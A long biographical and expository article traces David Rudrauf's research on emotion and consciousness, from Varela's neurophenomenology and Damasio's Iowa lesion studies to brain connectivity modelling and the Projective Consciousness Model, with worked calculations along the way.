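# David Rudrauf: a career from neurophenomenology and the neuroscience of emotion to Geneva and Paris-Saclay

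## Paris: a doctorate begun with Francisco Varela

David Rudrauf is a cognitive neuroscientist who studies emotion and consciousness. With colleagues, he developed the Projective Consciousness Model, a mathematical account of conscious experience. He began his doctorate in Paris with the Chilean neurobiologist Francisco Varela and continued it in Iowa with the neurologist Antonio Damasio. He later led a laboratory at the University of Geneva and now holds a junior professorship chair at Université Paris-Saclay.

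Varela worked in France from 1986 until his death in 2001, as a research director at the CNRS, the national research agency, with a laboratory at the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris. In an interview that Bächler, Poblete and Poblete published in *Francisco Varela* (2012), Rudrauf recalled arriving there as a young scientist who wanted to know how the brain produces consciousness. He had other laboratories to choose from. He thought France suited Varela because a CNRS researcher is a civil servant whose salary does not depend on the next grant, and so is freer to pursue unfashionable questions.

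Varela was asking an unfashionable question, how to relate brain activity to a person's own account of their experience. A neuroscientist can record someone's brain while the person looks at a picture, and the person can describe what looking at it was like, but there was no agreed method for combining the two. In *Neurophenomenology* (2003), Antoine Lutz, a member of Varela's team, and the philosopher Evan Thompson noted that people's reports about their own experience can be wrong, and that reporting can change the experience. Even a perfect report would leave an "explanatory gap", since it is unclear how to relate a description of experience to a description of neurons. They distinguished this gap from the "hard problem", the metaphysical question of whether one can derive experience from physical nature at all. Varela had offered his programme as a remedy for the hard problem, but on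 their reading he rejected the opposition of mind and matter from which it starts, rather than trying to solve it on its own terms.

### From the living cell to conscious experience

In 2003 Rudrauf, Lutz and fellow team members Diego Cosmelli, Jean-Philippe Lachaux and Michel Le Van Quyen published a long review of Varela's thought, *From autopoiesis to neurophenomenology*. It argues that his late work on consciousness rests on his early work on what makes a cell alive, and that the path from one to the other follows a definite order.

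The starting point is autopoiesis, or self-production, an idea that Varela and Humberto Maturana developed in Chile. A cell's chemical reactions make the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue, so neither lasts without the other. Maturana and Varela proposed that this loop, in which a system continually produces its own components and boundary, distinguishes living things.

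A system has operational closure when its processes, which need not be chemical, depend on one another in a circle, so that the network keeps itself going. Varela thought that the nervous system meets this condition, because neural activity mostly leads to more neural activity. Light and sound still disturb the animal, but its own structure determines what the disturbance does, so Maturana and Varela disliked talk of "inputs" that instruct an organism. When an organism and its surroundings disturb each other repeatedly over a long period, their structures change in step, which Maturana and Varela called structural coupling.

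Enaction extends the idea to knowledge. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Varela, Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that an organism brings forth a world through its history of coupling with its surroundings. Its body and senses determine which differences in those surroundings matter to it. A bee and a person in the same meadow see different colours, and neither sees the meadow's true colours. Varela opposed the cognitive science that treated thinking as manipulating symbols that stand for a ready-made world. He wanted a middle way between realism, in which the mind copies what is already there, and idealism, in which it projects what is inside.

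The review particularly emphasizes circular causality. In a closed system the parts produce the whole, and the whole limits what the parts can do, as a membrane limits the reactions that made it. Rudrauf told his interviewers that nonlinear differential equations can describe this well, with boundary conditions acting like a field on local interactions. For Varela, circular causality made it possible that a conscious state, as a large-scale pattern, could affect the neurons that compose it without a separate mental substance.

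Varela intended neurophenomenology, which he announced in 1996, to give scientists a way to study experience. Researchers combine trained first-person reports with brain recordings and analyse them using the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how a system's state changes over time. The training adapts the epoché, a practice described by Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. The subject suspends beliefs about what is going on, turns attention from the object to the act of experiencing it, and stays open to whatever appears. Husserl, who had been a mathematician, also recommended varying an experience to find out what stays the same, and researchers use these "invariants" when analysing the brain recordings. Varela expected experienced Buddhist meditators to be good at this. Rudrauf gives the example of a person who can lie in a scanner and return to the same mental state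 150 times.

Varela called the relation between the two kinds of data "mutual constraints". If careful description finds a stable structure in experience, researchers have a reason to look for something similar in the brain, and if the recordings show a change that the subject did not mention, the subject has a reason to examine the experience again. The interviewers asked Rudrauf whether this was the same as saying that consciousness acts on the brain, and he said it was not, at least to a first approximation. Mutual constraints are a way for two investigations to guide each other, whereas consciousness acting on the brain would be causation from whole to part within the organism.

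Varela hoped that the constraints would eventually become tight enough to allow what he called "generative passages". Researchers would then have a third level of description, conceptual and mathematical, connecting experience and biology. Rudrauf said in 2012 that hardly anyone had worked on this part of the programme, which he was trying to do with projective geometry.

### An experiment on readiness

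Lutz, Lachaux, Jacques Martinerie and Varela published the team's main demonstration of the method in 2002. Rudrauf was not an author. The experiment examined why the brain responds differently each time a person sees the same thing, a variation that researchers usually average out as noise. Lutz and his colleagues suspected that much of it came from the subject's state of mind just before the stimulus.

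Four people took part. On each trial, the subject stared for seven seconds at a flat pattern of dots. The pattern then changed slightly, introducing small offsets between what the two eyes saw, and a three-dimensional shape emerged. The subject pressed a button when the shape was complete and then briefly described the experience. Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity (the electroencephalogram, or EEG) throughout.

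The subjects themselves supplied the categories for these descriptions. During training they repeated the task many times while the experimenters asked open questions, such as what they had felt before and after the image appeared. Lutz and Thompson report that most trials fell under "steady readiness", in which subjects felt present and well prepared. In "fragmented readiness" they had made an effort to prepare, but tiredness or inner speech got in the way. In "unreadiness" the image interrupted an unrelated thought. Two subjects entered this state by accident, and the other two brought it on deliberately, for example by making plans.

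The team then sorted the EEG recordings by category and compared their phase synchrony. The phase of a brain rhythm is its position in its cycle, expressed as an angle. Two regions are in phase synchrony when the difference between their angles stays constant, regardless of how strong the signals are. Varela cared about this because he thought that each conscious moment depends on temporary coordination between distant brain regions, and a steady phase difference is a plausible sign of it.

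To calculate it, take N measurements of the phase difference Δφ and let C be the average of their cosines and S the average of their sines. The phase-locking value, in the form that appears in *EEG Phase Synchronization in Persons With Depression Subjected to Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, is then

PLV = |(1/N) Σ e^(iΔφ)| = √(C² + S²)

The result lies between 0 and 1. If four measurements give differences of 10°, 20°, 30° and 20°, then C is 0.933, S is 0.339, and the phase-locking value is 0.99, which is almost perfect synchrony. If the differences are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the cosines and the sines each cancel out, and the value is 0. A constant difference of 180° gives exactly 1, so two regions can be perfectly synchronous even when one peaks while the other is at its lowest.

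Researchers can average over successive moments or over repeated trials. *Hippocampal‐Prelimbic Coupling During Context‐Dependent Extinction Retrieval in Rats*, a study of memory, used sliding windows of 250 milliseconds and cited Varela and Lachaux for the approach. *Frequency-specific coupling in fronto-parieto-occipital cortical circuits underlie active tactile discrimination* averaged across trials, and shuffled the trials 100 times to estimate how much synchrony chance would produce. Rudrauf worked on the measure too. Lutz and Thompson cite a forthcoming paper of his when they suggest that the brain's synchronies are more complex than the ones researchers had examined so far.

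For one subject in the 2002 experiment, Lutz and Thompson compare 154 trials of steady readiness with 38 of spontaneous unreadiness. When he felt ready, signals from the frontal electrodes synchronized before the image appeared and stayed synchronized through the trial, and he pressed the button after 300 milliseconds on average. When he felt unready, there was no stable pattern before the image. When it appeared, weak synchrony mixed with a widespread loss of synchrony between the front and back of the head, and he took 600 milliseconds to respond. He had described the ready trials as continuous and the unready ones as a break in the flow of his thoughts.

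In all four subjects, fast activity between 30 and 70 cycles per second increased before the image on the prepared trials. The location, frequency and timing of the synchrony varied widely between subjects, but each person's pattern stayed stable over several days. In one subject, frontal synchrony at 36 cycles per second increased in the last second or so before the image in all three recordings, which had 59, 60 and 35 trials.

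The reports seem to have tracked a real difference in the brain that was present before the stimulus and that averaging all the trials would have hidden. How much the reports themselves contributed is harder to tell. Subjects gave them after pressing the button, so a quick and easy response could have persuaded someone that he had been ready all along. Sorting the same trials by reaction time alone would help to settle this, but Lutz and Thompson describe no such comparison. They do answer a different objection, that training replaces ordinary experience with something else, by arguing that people who learn to taste wine change their experience and also find out something about it. They accept, though, that results from trained subjects may not generalise.

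In this experiment the reports guided the analysis of the brain data, but the brain data did not guide the reports. The team's work on epilepsy is better evidence that first-person reports can lead to discoveries. Froese and Sykes, in *The pragmatics, embodiment, and efficacy of lived experience*, treat it as a proof of concept. Researchers had assumed that a characteristic loss of synchrony around the source of a seizure began about five minutes beforehand. In careful interviews, patients recalled changes in their experience that began hours before. The team went back to recordings from electrodes inside the skull and found that the loss of synchrony also began earlier, around five hours before the seizure. The patients knew that a seizure had followed, so hindsight may have coloured their accounts. But those accounts gave the researchers a reason to search the earlier data, which they had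 not had before.

### Rudrauf's view of Varela

Varela died on 28 May 2001, before Rudrauf had finished his thesis. (The introduction to the 2012 interview gives October 2001 and an age of 54, but Varela was born on 7 September 1946 and would have been 55 by October.) Rudrauf moved to Damasio's group to complete the work.

Rudrauf remembered Varela with affection, as an open and likeable supervisor who gave his students time to think. Varela practised Buddhism and had helped to start a series of meetings between scientists and the Dalai Lama. Rudrauf said that some of Varela's admirers saw him as a prophet and hoped to use him to bring spirituality back into science. Rudrauf, who described himself as very anti-religious, thought this somewhat dangerous. He did not blame Varela, whom he found discreet about his Buddhism and critical of that side of himself.

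Rudrauf found Varela's ideas too general. Varela would announce an idea, a method and a direction, and after his death many people did not know what to do with them. Rudrauf was especially doubtful about enaction, the idea that an organism meets the world on terms set by its own organisation. It seemed to him true but not new, since Kant had already argued that the mind brings its own structure to knowledge, and it does not tell a scientist what to do next. He was kinder to neurophenomenology, which at least proposes a way of working, but he granted that critics can fairly ask whether it adds anything to ordinary correlations between brain activity and reports of experience. Part of his defence was that scientists had long refused to look for such correlations because they considered these reports unreliable.

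Rudrauf was much more reserved about Varela's ideas in the interview than in the 2003 review. He said in the interview that Varela had not yet managed to connect all the points, and that Varela had thought so too. In the review, Rudrauf and his co-authors had presented the ideas as a connected whole, a "biophysics of being". Biological autonomy explains how an organism comes to have an identity, embodiment explains how a mind arises in it, and neurophenomenology supplies a rigorous way of tying experience to the underlying biology.

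The two positions are compatible up to a point. A theory can be coherent and still give little guidance about which experiment to run, and the 2002 study tends to support Rudrauf. Its procedure depends on trained reports and on phase synchrony, and a researcher with no opinion about autopoiesis could have carried it out. Lutz and Thompson, who defended the programme, wrote in 2003 that they did not yet claim it had bridged the explanatory gap, only that it proposed a way of working towards this. Much later, Froese and Sykes find that neuroscientists have accepted first-person methods as a tool but have paid less attention to the body beyond the brain, and have barely explored Varela's most ambitious idea, that experience itself affects what the brain does.

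Rudrauf came to value Varela more after leaving Paris. In the United States he met researchers who dismissed new approaches without considering them, and he began to understand what Varela had faced in trying to bring phenomenology back into a science that had no place for it. He reread Varela and found what he called a gold mine in Husserl, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Jean-Paul Sartre. By 2012 he regarded Varela as a kind of intellectual guide, though he could not say which parts of his scientific practice Varela had influenced.

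## Iowa: emotion, feeling and brain damage in Antonio Damasio's group

At the University of Iowa, Rudrauf continued his thesis with Damasio, who studied emotion in people with brain damage. Rudrauf told Bächler and colleagues that Damasio had respected Varela and thought him intellectually rich and open. According to *David Rudrauf* on Neurotree, a user-editable academic family tree, he finished in 2005 with Damasio and Varela as supervisors. The thesis was called *Aspects of the dynamics of the human cerebral cortex during induction of emotion*, and his later papers on that subject, with Damasio as co-author, are consistent with the entry. He then took a postdoctoral position in Iowa with Thomas Grabowski.

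### Emotion and feeling

Damasio distinguishes emotion from feeling, although the words mean much the same in everyday speech. An emotion is a set of responses in the body and brain, such as a faster heartbeat, tense muscles and the release of hormones into the blood. A feeling is the person's experience of those responses. The idea goes back to William James, who thought that we perceive our emotions by perceiving what happens in our bodies. On this view, an observer can measure the emotion, but only the person who has it can report the feeling that follows.

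The Iowa group wanted to study emotion and feeling separately. In a 2002 project summary on Grantome, a database of American research grants, the group said it had so far concentrated on how people recognise emotion, mostly in faces, and would now turn to how they express and experience it. The group also kept a registry of patients with brain damage, where it could look for people who had lost one of these abilities but kept another.

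To explain why bodily responses are experienced at all, Rudrauf and Damasio hypothesized that feeling arises from "resistance to variance", roughly an organism's effort to stay on course while events, and its own reactions to them, push it off. This hypothesis is the subject of their 2006 chapter *The Biological Basis of Subjectivity*, listed in Philosophie.ch's *David Rudrauf*.

Rudrauf and Damasio described arousal and attention as a kind of controlled over-excitation, in which the brain becomes more responsive and has to keep that responsiveness in check. They thought this puts the organism into a real state of tension, which could be what we experience as feeling. For example, when a horn startles a driver in the middle of a turn, her heart jumps, and a moment later the effects reach her brain as a second disturbance, caused by her own body. She wants to look round, but she also has to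 finish the turn. Her nervous system has inertia and cannot change direction at once, so to keep driving she has to hold these tendencies together and give some of them priority.

Rudrauf and Damasio presented the hypothesis as a conjecture. It connects feeling to something biologists can measure, and it suggests why feelings are strong when we are startled or torn. It does not close the explanatory gap. A suspension bridge in a gale is also under tension and resists being pushed about, but nobody supposes that it feels anything. Rudrauf and Damasio could reply that a bridge has no competing aims and does not disturb itself, but they would still have to explain why competing aims and self-disturbance should produce experience.

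### The first half-second of an emotion

If feeling depends on registering the body's response, brain regions that map the body should become active soon after those that assess what the person has seen. In *Enter feelings*, Rudrauf, Lachaux and colleagues (2009) tested this using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields from brain activity millisecond by millisecond. Participants looked at pleasant, unpleasant and neutral pictures and afterwards rated their feelings.

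Activity began in early visual cortex, between 70 and 200 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Between 200 and 350 milliseconds it spread along the ventral visual stream, the route on the underside of the brain used to identify objects, and reached the temporal pole and the orbitofrontal cortex above the eyes. Emotional pictures already produced a larger response than neutral ones in this period, which the team interpreted as appraisal. The most important result for Damasio's theory came between 350 and 500 milliseconds, when pleasant and unpleasant pictures both produced stronger responses than neutral ones in somatosensory cortex, which maps the body, and in orbitofrontal, ventromedial prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex. These responses correlated with how aroused the participants said they felt.

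The heart also reacted within the first 500 milliseconds. For beats in that period, the interval relative to the preceding beat was longer with unpleasant pictures than with neutral ones. The body therefore changed early enough, in principle, for the brain to represent the change.

The order of events in *Enter feelings* matches what Damasio's theory predicts, but the experiment could not show that the body's response caused the somatosensory activity. The brain might simulate a bodily change without input from the body, which the theory also allows. Arousing pictures also hold people's attention, which could raise both the brain responses and the ratings. The locations of the brain activity are estimates, because MEG sensors are outside the head and different arrangements of sources inside it can produce the same magnetic field.

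A year earlier, in *Rapid interactions between the ventral visual stream and emotion-related structures* (2008), Rudrauf and colleagues had asked how the emotional meaning of a picture can attract attention before the visual system has finished analysing it. In a "two-stage" model, signals travel along the ventral stream to emotion-related structures such as the amygdala, which then send feedback to visual areas. A "two-pathway" model adds a shortcut, so some signals arrive sooner. The team built computer models of both kinds, with realistic large-scale wiring and neural biophysics, and compared their predictions with MEG recordings from people viewing arousing pictures. The two-pathway models clearly matched the recordings better.

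The comparison did not show which of two routes the shortcut takes, because models with either were plausible. One would run from the retina through the midbrain and bypass the cortex, and the other would consist of long fibre bundles that directly join distant parts of the cortex. The review *The Language, Tone and Prosody of Emotions* (2016) mentions one reason to take the cortical route seriously. A patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides processed fearful faces normally, although the midbrain route is supposed to lead to the amygdala. In a later MEG study, *Mapping the Spatiotemporal Evolution of Emotional Processing* (2018), researchers found a response in the lower frontal cortex after only about 60 milliseconds and took it as support for two pathways. A shortcut would produce such an early response, but the timing does not show which route the signal took.

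### What a lesion map can find

MEG can show when a region is active, but not whether the person needs it. To find that out, the Iowa group used lesion mapping, which compares patients who have damage in a region with patients who do not. Researchers draw each patient's damage onto a standard brain. At each location, they compare the number of patients with damage there who have a given deficit with the number who don't. They then have to decide how large a difference must be for them to accept it as real.

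Exaly's list of his publications, *David Rudrauf* (2024), includes two 2008 papers on the method. One concerns this threshold and applies it to patients who have trouble naming or recognising particular categories of things.

A hypothetical example shows why the threshold matters. Thirty patients take a naming test, and 10 have a deficit. At one location in the brain, only two patients have damage, and both have the deficit. If damage there had nothing to do with naming, any two of the 30 patients would be equally likely to have it. Of the 435 possible pairs, 45 consist of two patients with the deficit, so the one-sided exact probability of this result is 45/435, or about 0.10. This is the strongest result possible when only two patients have damage at that location, so the study cannot reach the usual cut-off of 0.05 there, even if the region is essential for naming.

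If three such patients all have the deficit, the probability falls to 120/4060, or about 0.03. But if one of the three names things normally, the probability of a result at least that strong rises to 1020/4060, or about 0.25.

A real map also has thousands of locations, and some will reach 0.03 by chance. Correcting for just 100 independent tests would lower the cut-off to 0.0005, and researchers would then need six patients with damage at the same spot, all with the deficit. Strokes follow the arteries, so some regions are rarely damaged. A blank area on a lesion map may mean the region does not matter, or only that too few patients had damage there.

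*Neural Correlates of Impaired Self-awareness of Deficits after Acquired Brain Injury*, a systematic review, describes a study in which the patients' lesions overlapped too little for a formal test. The reviewers took this to mean that the lesions had no obvious relationship to self-awareness, but with so little overlap the study could hardly have detected one.

Rudrauf's other 2008 paper set out to incorporate disconnection formally into group studies. An injury can leave two regions intact but cut the fibres between them, and the patient may then lose an ability that needs both regions. Patients with the same problem may have cuts at different points along the same bundle, so no single location stands out on an ordinary lesion map.

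### A man with almost no insula

Group maps are of little use for studying very rare patterns of brain damage, such as that of a man whom the Iowa researchers call R, or Roger. In 1980, when he was 28, a viral infection called herpes simplex encephalitis destroyed much of his brain. He lost about 90% of his insula (a region of cortex hidden in a fold on each side of the brain), about 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex, and his amygdala on both sides. His hippocampus was also damaged, and he has profound amnesia for events since his illness. He cannot smell or taste, but his intelligence is normal, and most people who meet him have no idea that anything is wrong.

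His case could test a theory of the neuroanatomist Bud Craig. In *How do you feel--now?*, Craig (2009) held that the anterior insula represents the state of the body, and that this representation is the basis for all subjective feelings from the body and perhaps for emotional awareness. If he was right, R should not be able to feel his heart beating.

Sahib Khalsa and Rudrauf designed a test of this and published it in 2009, with Khalsa as first author. They gave R and a group of healthy people isoproterenol, a drug that makes the heart beat faster and harder. R could feel his heartbeat, but when the researchers numbed his skin he lost the sensation completely, even at high doses, while the healthy participants kept it. The University of Iowa (2009) summarised the conclusion as two parallel pathways, one involving the insula and the other the sense of touch, and R had only touch to rely on.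 The experiment is good evidence that the insula is not necessary for feeling the heartbeat. It also suggests that the insula and the regions connected to it contribute, since people who had them could still feel their heartbeat when their skin was numbed.

A single patient can refute the claim that a brain region is necessary for a function if he still has the function and the region is really gone. His case cannot show how an ordinary brain performs that function, and it does not by itself show which of his surviving regions perform it for him.

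Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012) then asked whether R was aware of himself, in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage*. Carissa Philippi, a doctoral student of Rudrauf's, was first author and Rudrauf was last, the usual place for the senior researcher. The philosophers Kenneth Williford and Gregory Landini were co-authors.

An experimenter secretly wiped black eye shadow on R's nose and, 15 minutes later, sat him in front of a mirror. He wiped the eye shadow off and wondered aloud how it had got there. He went through 32 photographs, half of which included him, and made no mistakes on either of two days. In another task, he moved a box across a screen while the computer took away his control part of the time. His sense of control fell as his real control did, as it did in healthy people. He also found tickling himself less ticklish than being tickled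 by the experimenter.

R's view of his own character was stable. When he completed a personality questionnaire twice, a year apart, his two sets of answers agreed slightly more closely (0.75) than those of 53 healthy people (0.71). In a two-hour interview he made jokes and called himself a "normal person with a bad memory". When the interviewer suggested that R was aware of the interviewer's awareness, R replied, "I'm aware that you're aware that I'm aware."

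He did less well on other tests. When the researchers cropped the photographs to show only faces, he recognised himself in 8 of 16. He described himself as introverted, as he had been before the illness, but his mother and sister found him outgoing. He also insisted that he could smell. Blindfolded, he could not identify a lemon, but once he saw it he said he could smell it, and supposed that "sight makes things easier". R is plainly aware of himself but also mistaken about himself in important ways, so "preserved" applies mainly to his awareness.

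### Objections and contrary cases

Critics of the heartbeat study had pointed out that small patches of R's left insula and anterior cingulate survive. Philippi and colleagues replied that these amount to about 10% of the insula and 1% of the cingulate, that most of the tissue looks abnormal, and that activity in the remaining anterior insula showed no sign of its normal coordination with other regions. They added that, even with these patches, R could not feel his heartbeat once his skin was numb.

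The argument from the numbed skin is strong, at least for the heartbeat. The other arguments are weaker than they sound. Although the overall figure is 10%, about 27% of the left anterior insula may remain, and the anterior insula is the part that matters to Craig's theory. The evidence that this tissue is disconnected comes from a qualitative analysis of one patient's scans, which the team made during a finger-tapping task rather than at rest.

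A second case provides a stronger answer to the objection. In *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013) studied a patient who had lost the insula on both sides to the same disease, and found all aspects of feeling intact. They suggested that basic feelings arise first below the cortex, centrally in the brainstem, and that the cortex mostly relates feelings to thinking, such as decision-making and imagination.

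Recovery is harder to rule out. R had had decades to adapt, and Philippi and her colleagues accepted that other regions might have taken over. Caregivers recalled that he had seemed basically self-aware within two weeks of the injury, but these were informal reports. The team also argued that if other regions can take over, the lost ones were not necessary. This is correct, but the insula may still normally support self-awareness in people who have one.

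Other patients suggest that the insula plays some part in sensing the heartbeat. In *Disentangling interoception* (2015), a stroke patient with insula damage was poor at sensing the heartbeat but processed external signals normally. A second patient, with damage to connections beneath the cortex, had no such difficulty. The researchers concluded that the right insula has a critical role, yet R has no right insula. The results may be compatible if touch helps more when a drug makes the heart pound than when it beats quietly. *Anterior insular cortex plays a critical role in interoceptive attention* (2019) concerns the narrower ability to attend deliberately to signals from the body, which someone could lose while still noticing a pounding heart.

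R could also still feel pain, possibly more strongly than normal. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015), again with Rudrauf as last author, reports that he kept his hand in water at 0 °C for 87 seconds on average, against 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. In three of four trials, his pain rating reached the top of the scale. The researchers suggested that the brain regions he had lost may do more to regulate pain than to produce the experience of it. R was 55 and the healthy men averaged 29, so the evidence that he felt more pain than normal is weaker than the evidence that he felt pain.

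People usually remember a word such as "stubborn" better if they have considered whether it describes them rather than someone else. *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (2023) gives a common explanation of this self-reference effect, which is that people compare the word with a rich set of beliefs about themselves. In another 2012 study, led by Philippi and again with Rudrauf as last author, patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, did not show the effect. Stendardi and colleagues later reported the same result in *Present and future self in memory* (2021).

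These patients had not lost their sense of self in general. The effect was also missing in the 2023 case, a person who had lost memories from before the amnesia began, so it seems to depend on access to self-knowledge as well as on one part of the brain. R appears to have a related problem, since he has a stable picture of himself but does not update it. His amnesia could explain that even without his prefrontal damage.

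### Doubts about reduction

As a young scientist, Rudrauf wanted to explain consciousness by reducing it to the brain. He told Bächler and colleagues that he had hoped for an identity theory and resisted the thought that equating consciousness with the brain might be impossible. Working with patients changed his view. Brain damage could alter and impair their minds, but only very severe damage destroyed consciousness. Even badly injured patients kept what Damasio calls core consciousness, a basic awareness of oneself in relation to one's surroundings. By 2012 Rudrauf thought it unclear whether an identity theory was possible.

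This conclusion does not follow from the patients' cases. R lost regions that some theorists had considered essential, but he kept most of his brainstem, his thalamus and the back of his cortex. Rudrauf and his co-authors suggested that self-awareness emerges from interactions among such regions. Someone who identifies the mind with the activity of that whole network can accept every result from Iowa. The cases do count against identifying the mind with the insula or any other single region that a patient can lose while remaining conscious.

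Rudrauf did not become a dualist. He said that researchers should study how mind and brain work together, and that they had yet to discover many basic principles of the brain and of the physical world. He said this had brought him closer to Varela.

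## From brain imaging in France to a model of consciousness in Geneva

After Iowa, Rudrauf returned to France to study how brain regions influence one another. He worked in Paris at the Laboratoire d'Imagerie Fonctionnelle, part of the medical research institute Inserm, and then in Grenoble with the neuroscientist Olivier David. The exact dates of these posts are unclear. He co-authored *Resting State Networks' Corticotopy* (Mesmoudi, Perlbarg and colleagues, 2013), another paper from the Paris laboratory in 2014, and a paper with David's group in 2016.

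### How far anatomy explains brain activity

Two brain regions are functionally connected if their activity tends to rise and fall together, and structurally connected if nerve fibres join them. In *Relating Structure and Function in the Human Brain* (2014), Messé, Rudrauf and colleagues asked how much of the brain's functional connectivity can be explained by its structural connectivity. They scanned 21 healthy volunteers at rest, divided each brain into 160 regions, and calculated how strongly activity in each pair of regions was correlated. They estimated the structural connections using another type of scan, which tracks water diffusing along nerve fibres.

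The team then fed the wiring into eight computer models of brain activity. The simplest treats the activity in each region as a weighted sum of the activity in the regions connected to it, plus noise:

x = kSx + e

Here x is the activity, S the table of connections, k their overall strength and e the noise. The simplest model did best, although the team had expected more of the most complex ones, which simulated populations of neurons in biological detail. The simplest model's predictions correlated with the measured connectivity at 0.43, compared with 0.32 for the wiring alone. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variance explained, about 18% and 10%.

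Diffusion scans miss many of the fibres that cross between the hemispheres, so the team added an artificial connection between each region and its mirror image on the other side. The shares rose to 37% for the simplest model and 15% for the wiring alone. When the team shuffled the 80 added connections so that regions had the wrong partners, the predictions were worse than with no added connections. The original additions helped most for pairs of regions in opposite hemispheres, where the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.62, but the gain was also large for pairs with no direct connection, from 0.07 to 0.45. In the model, activity can pass between two unconnected regions through a third, so missing connections between the hemispheres make many predictions worse.

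That left 63% of the variance unexplained. *Brain Connectivity Studies on Structure-Function Relationships*, a later survey, attributes roughly this share to activity not directly related to anatomy, and concludes that researchers need models in which connectivity changes over time. Messé and colleagues also suspected that such changes matter, but were more careful about the figure. The unexplained variance also includes noise and errors in the wiring data, and adding the missing fibres had already reduced it by 19 percentage points.

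Correlations also cannot show which region influences which. Doctors sometimes place electrodes inside the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find the source of their seizures. A pulse at one electrode can evoke a response at another, which reveals the direction of influence. The pulse also contaminates the recording, so researchers usually discard the first 5 to 20 milliseconds, when responses along direct connections arrive. In *Stimulation artifact correction method for estimation of early cortico-cortical evoked potentials*, Trebaul, Rudrauf and colleagues (2016) modelled the contamination as the output of a simple electrical circuit and subtracted the version that best fitted each recording. In simulated data, this usually recovered the timing of early responses to within a millisecond, although the error was around five milliseconds at the lowest sampling rate.

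### An origin that introspection cannot find

During these years Rudrauf also looked for the mathematical link between experience and biology that Varela had hoped for. He worked with Williford and Landini, the two philosophers who had studied R. with him. Their chapter, *The Paradoxes of Subjectivity and the Projective Structure of Consciousness* (Williford, Rudrauf and Landini, 2012), connected the problem of subjectivity to projective geometry.

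Experience seems to have a point of origin that introspection never finds. A woman looking round a room sees it from somewhere, apparently just behind her eyes. If she tries to attend to that place, she finds only more things she experiences, such as the edge of her nose or a pressure in her head. She might conclude that a hidden observer sits there, but that observer would also need a point of view, and so another observer inside it. In hardproblem.ru's *self representationalism phenomenology and the hard problem*, Williford cites the chapter for a way to make sense of subjectivity without this inner observer, or homunculus.

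In a perspective drawing, the position of the artist's eye likewise determines where every line goes, but the eye is not in the drawing. Williford, Bennequin and colleagues (2018) make this comparison in *The Projective Consciousness Model and Phenomenal Selfhood*, and add that the origin of our perspective moves when we do. In an out-of-body experience, it can seem to leave the body.

### The Projective Consciousness Model

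Rudrauf developed the idea into a full model at the University of Geneva, which probably appointed him in 2015 or 2016. The university's 2015 guide to research in its psychology faculty, *Tout savoir sur la recherche en 2015*, lists no laboratory of his, and his laboratory's press list, *Dans les médias*, begins in August 2016. He could have arrived before his laboratory opened, so these dates are only approximate.

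Rudrauf and five colleagues, including the mathematician Daniel Bennequin and the neuroscientist Karl Friston, introduced the Projective Consciousness Model (PCM) in *A mathematical model of embodied consciousness* (2017). In the PCM, an agent's memory contains a world model, a mostly unconscious map of objects and their positions. The map uses ordinary Euclidean geometry, so a table in it is rectangular and has no near or far side. When the agent takes a perspective on the map, this produces the field of consciousness, in which the table's near side looks longer than its far side. The perspective can be from where the agent's body is, as in perception, or from somewhere else, as in imagination.

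Each perspective has a free energy, which is high when the agent's expectations conflict with what it senses or when it anticipates something it does not want. The agent looks for the perspective with the lowest free energy and acts on it. It then compares what happens with what it predicted, updates the map and starts again. In practice, free energy never falls to zero, so the agent keeps repeating the cycle.

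The change of perspective is a projective transformation, represented by an invertible 4×4 matrix. The transformation takes a point's three coordinates followed by a 1, multiplies these four numbers by the matrix, and divides the first three numbers of the result by the fourth. Multiplying every entry in the matrix by the same nonzero number makes no difference, because the division cancels it. If the fourth number of the result is zero, the resulting point is at infinity.

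Consider someone standing between railway tracks. Put the eye at the origin and the rails at x = ±1, one unit below eye level, and let d be the distance ahead. A suitable matrix for this view simply swaps the last two numbers. For the right-hand rail,

(1, −1, d, 1) → (1, −1, 1, d) → (1/d, −1/d, 1/d)

The rails therefore appear at ±1/d from the centre, which is ±0.5 at distance 2 and ±0.1 at distance 10. As d increases, both approach (0, 0, 0), the vanishing point. Turning or shifting the rails in Euclidean space would leave them two units apart. Because the matrix has an inverse, the agent can recover the map from the view, which it could not do from a flat photograph.

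The same mathematics places the missing origin outside the field. All nonzero multiples of the four numbers stand for the same point, so each point of the field corresponds to a line through the origin of a four-dimensional space. The origin, (0, 0, 0, 0), is on all these lines, so it corresponds to no point in the field. Williford and colleagues propose that this is why we cannot find our own point of view. They describe the fourth dimension as a parameter in a computation, not as an extra direction in physical space.

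This is an elegant account of why a view does not contain its viewpoint, but it does not explain why there is any experience of the view. Programs that draw three-dimensional scenes use the same coordinates, and the origin is missing from their scenes too. Williford and colleagues also claim that our ability to take perspectives cannot be explained without projective geometry. The railway example supports a weaker claim, since a surveyor could use Euclidean distances and angles to calculate how the tracks appear to narrow.

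Williford and colleagues answer the objection that experience might represent space in perspective without being organised that way itself, just as someone can think of a unicorn when there are no unicorns. Railway tracks do not physically meet at the horizon. If their convergence were part of what we perceive about them, we would constantly be representing them as both parallel and converging. Williford and colleagues think it simpler to treat the convergence as a property of the frame in which we experience the tracks.

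### Buying or baking a cake

In August 2017, a University of Geneva press release illustrated the model with a person who sees cakes in a shop window. The person imagines making the children happy at home later, either by buying an expensive cake or by baking one, which takes some effort. Baking has the lower anticipated free energy, so the person bakes.

The press release gives no figures, but a simplified calculation shows how this could work. Active inference can treat preferences as probabilities, as if the agent expected to get what it likes. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.5 to happy children and a tired parent, 0.2 to happy children and less money, and 0.05 to no cake. If the agent is certain of the outcome of each choice, and we ignore the rest of the formula, the free energy is −ln p, which is 0.69 for baking, 1.61 for buying and 3.00 for walking past.

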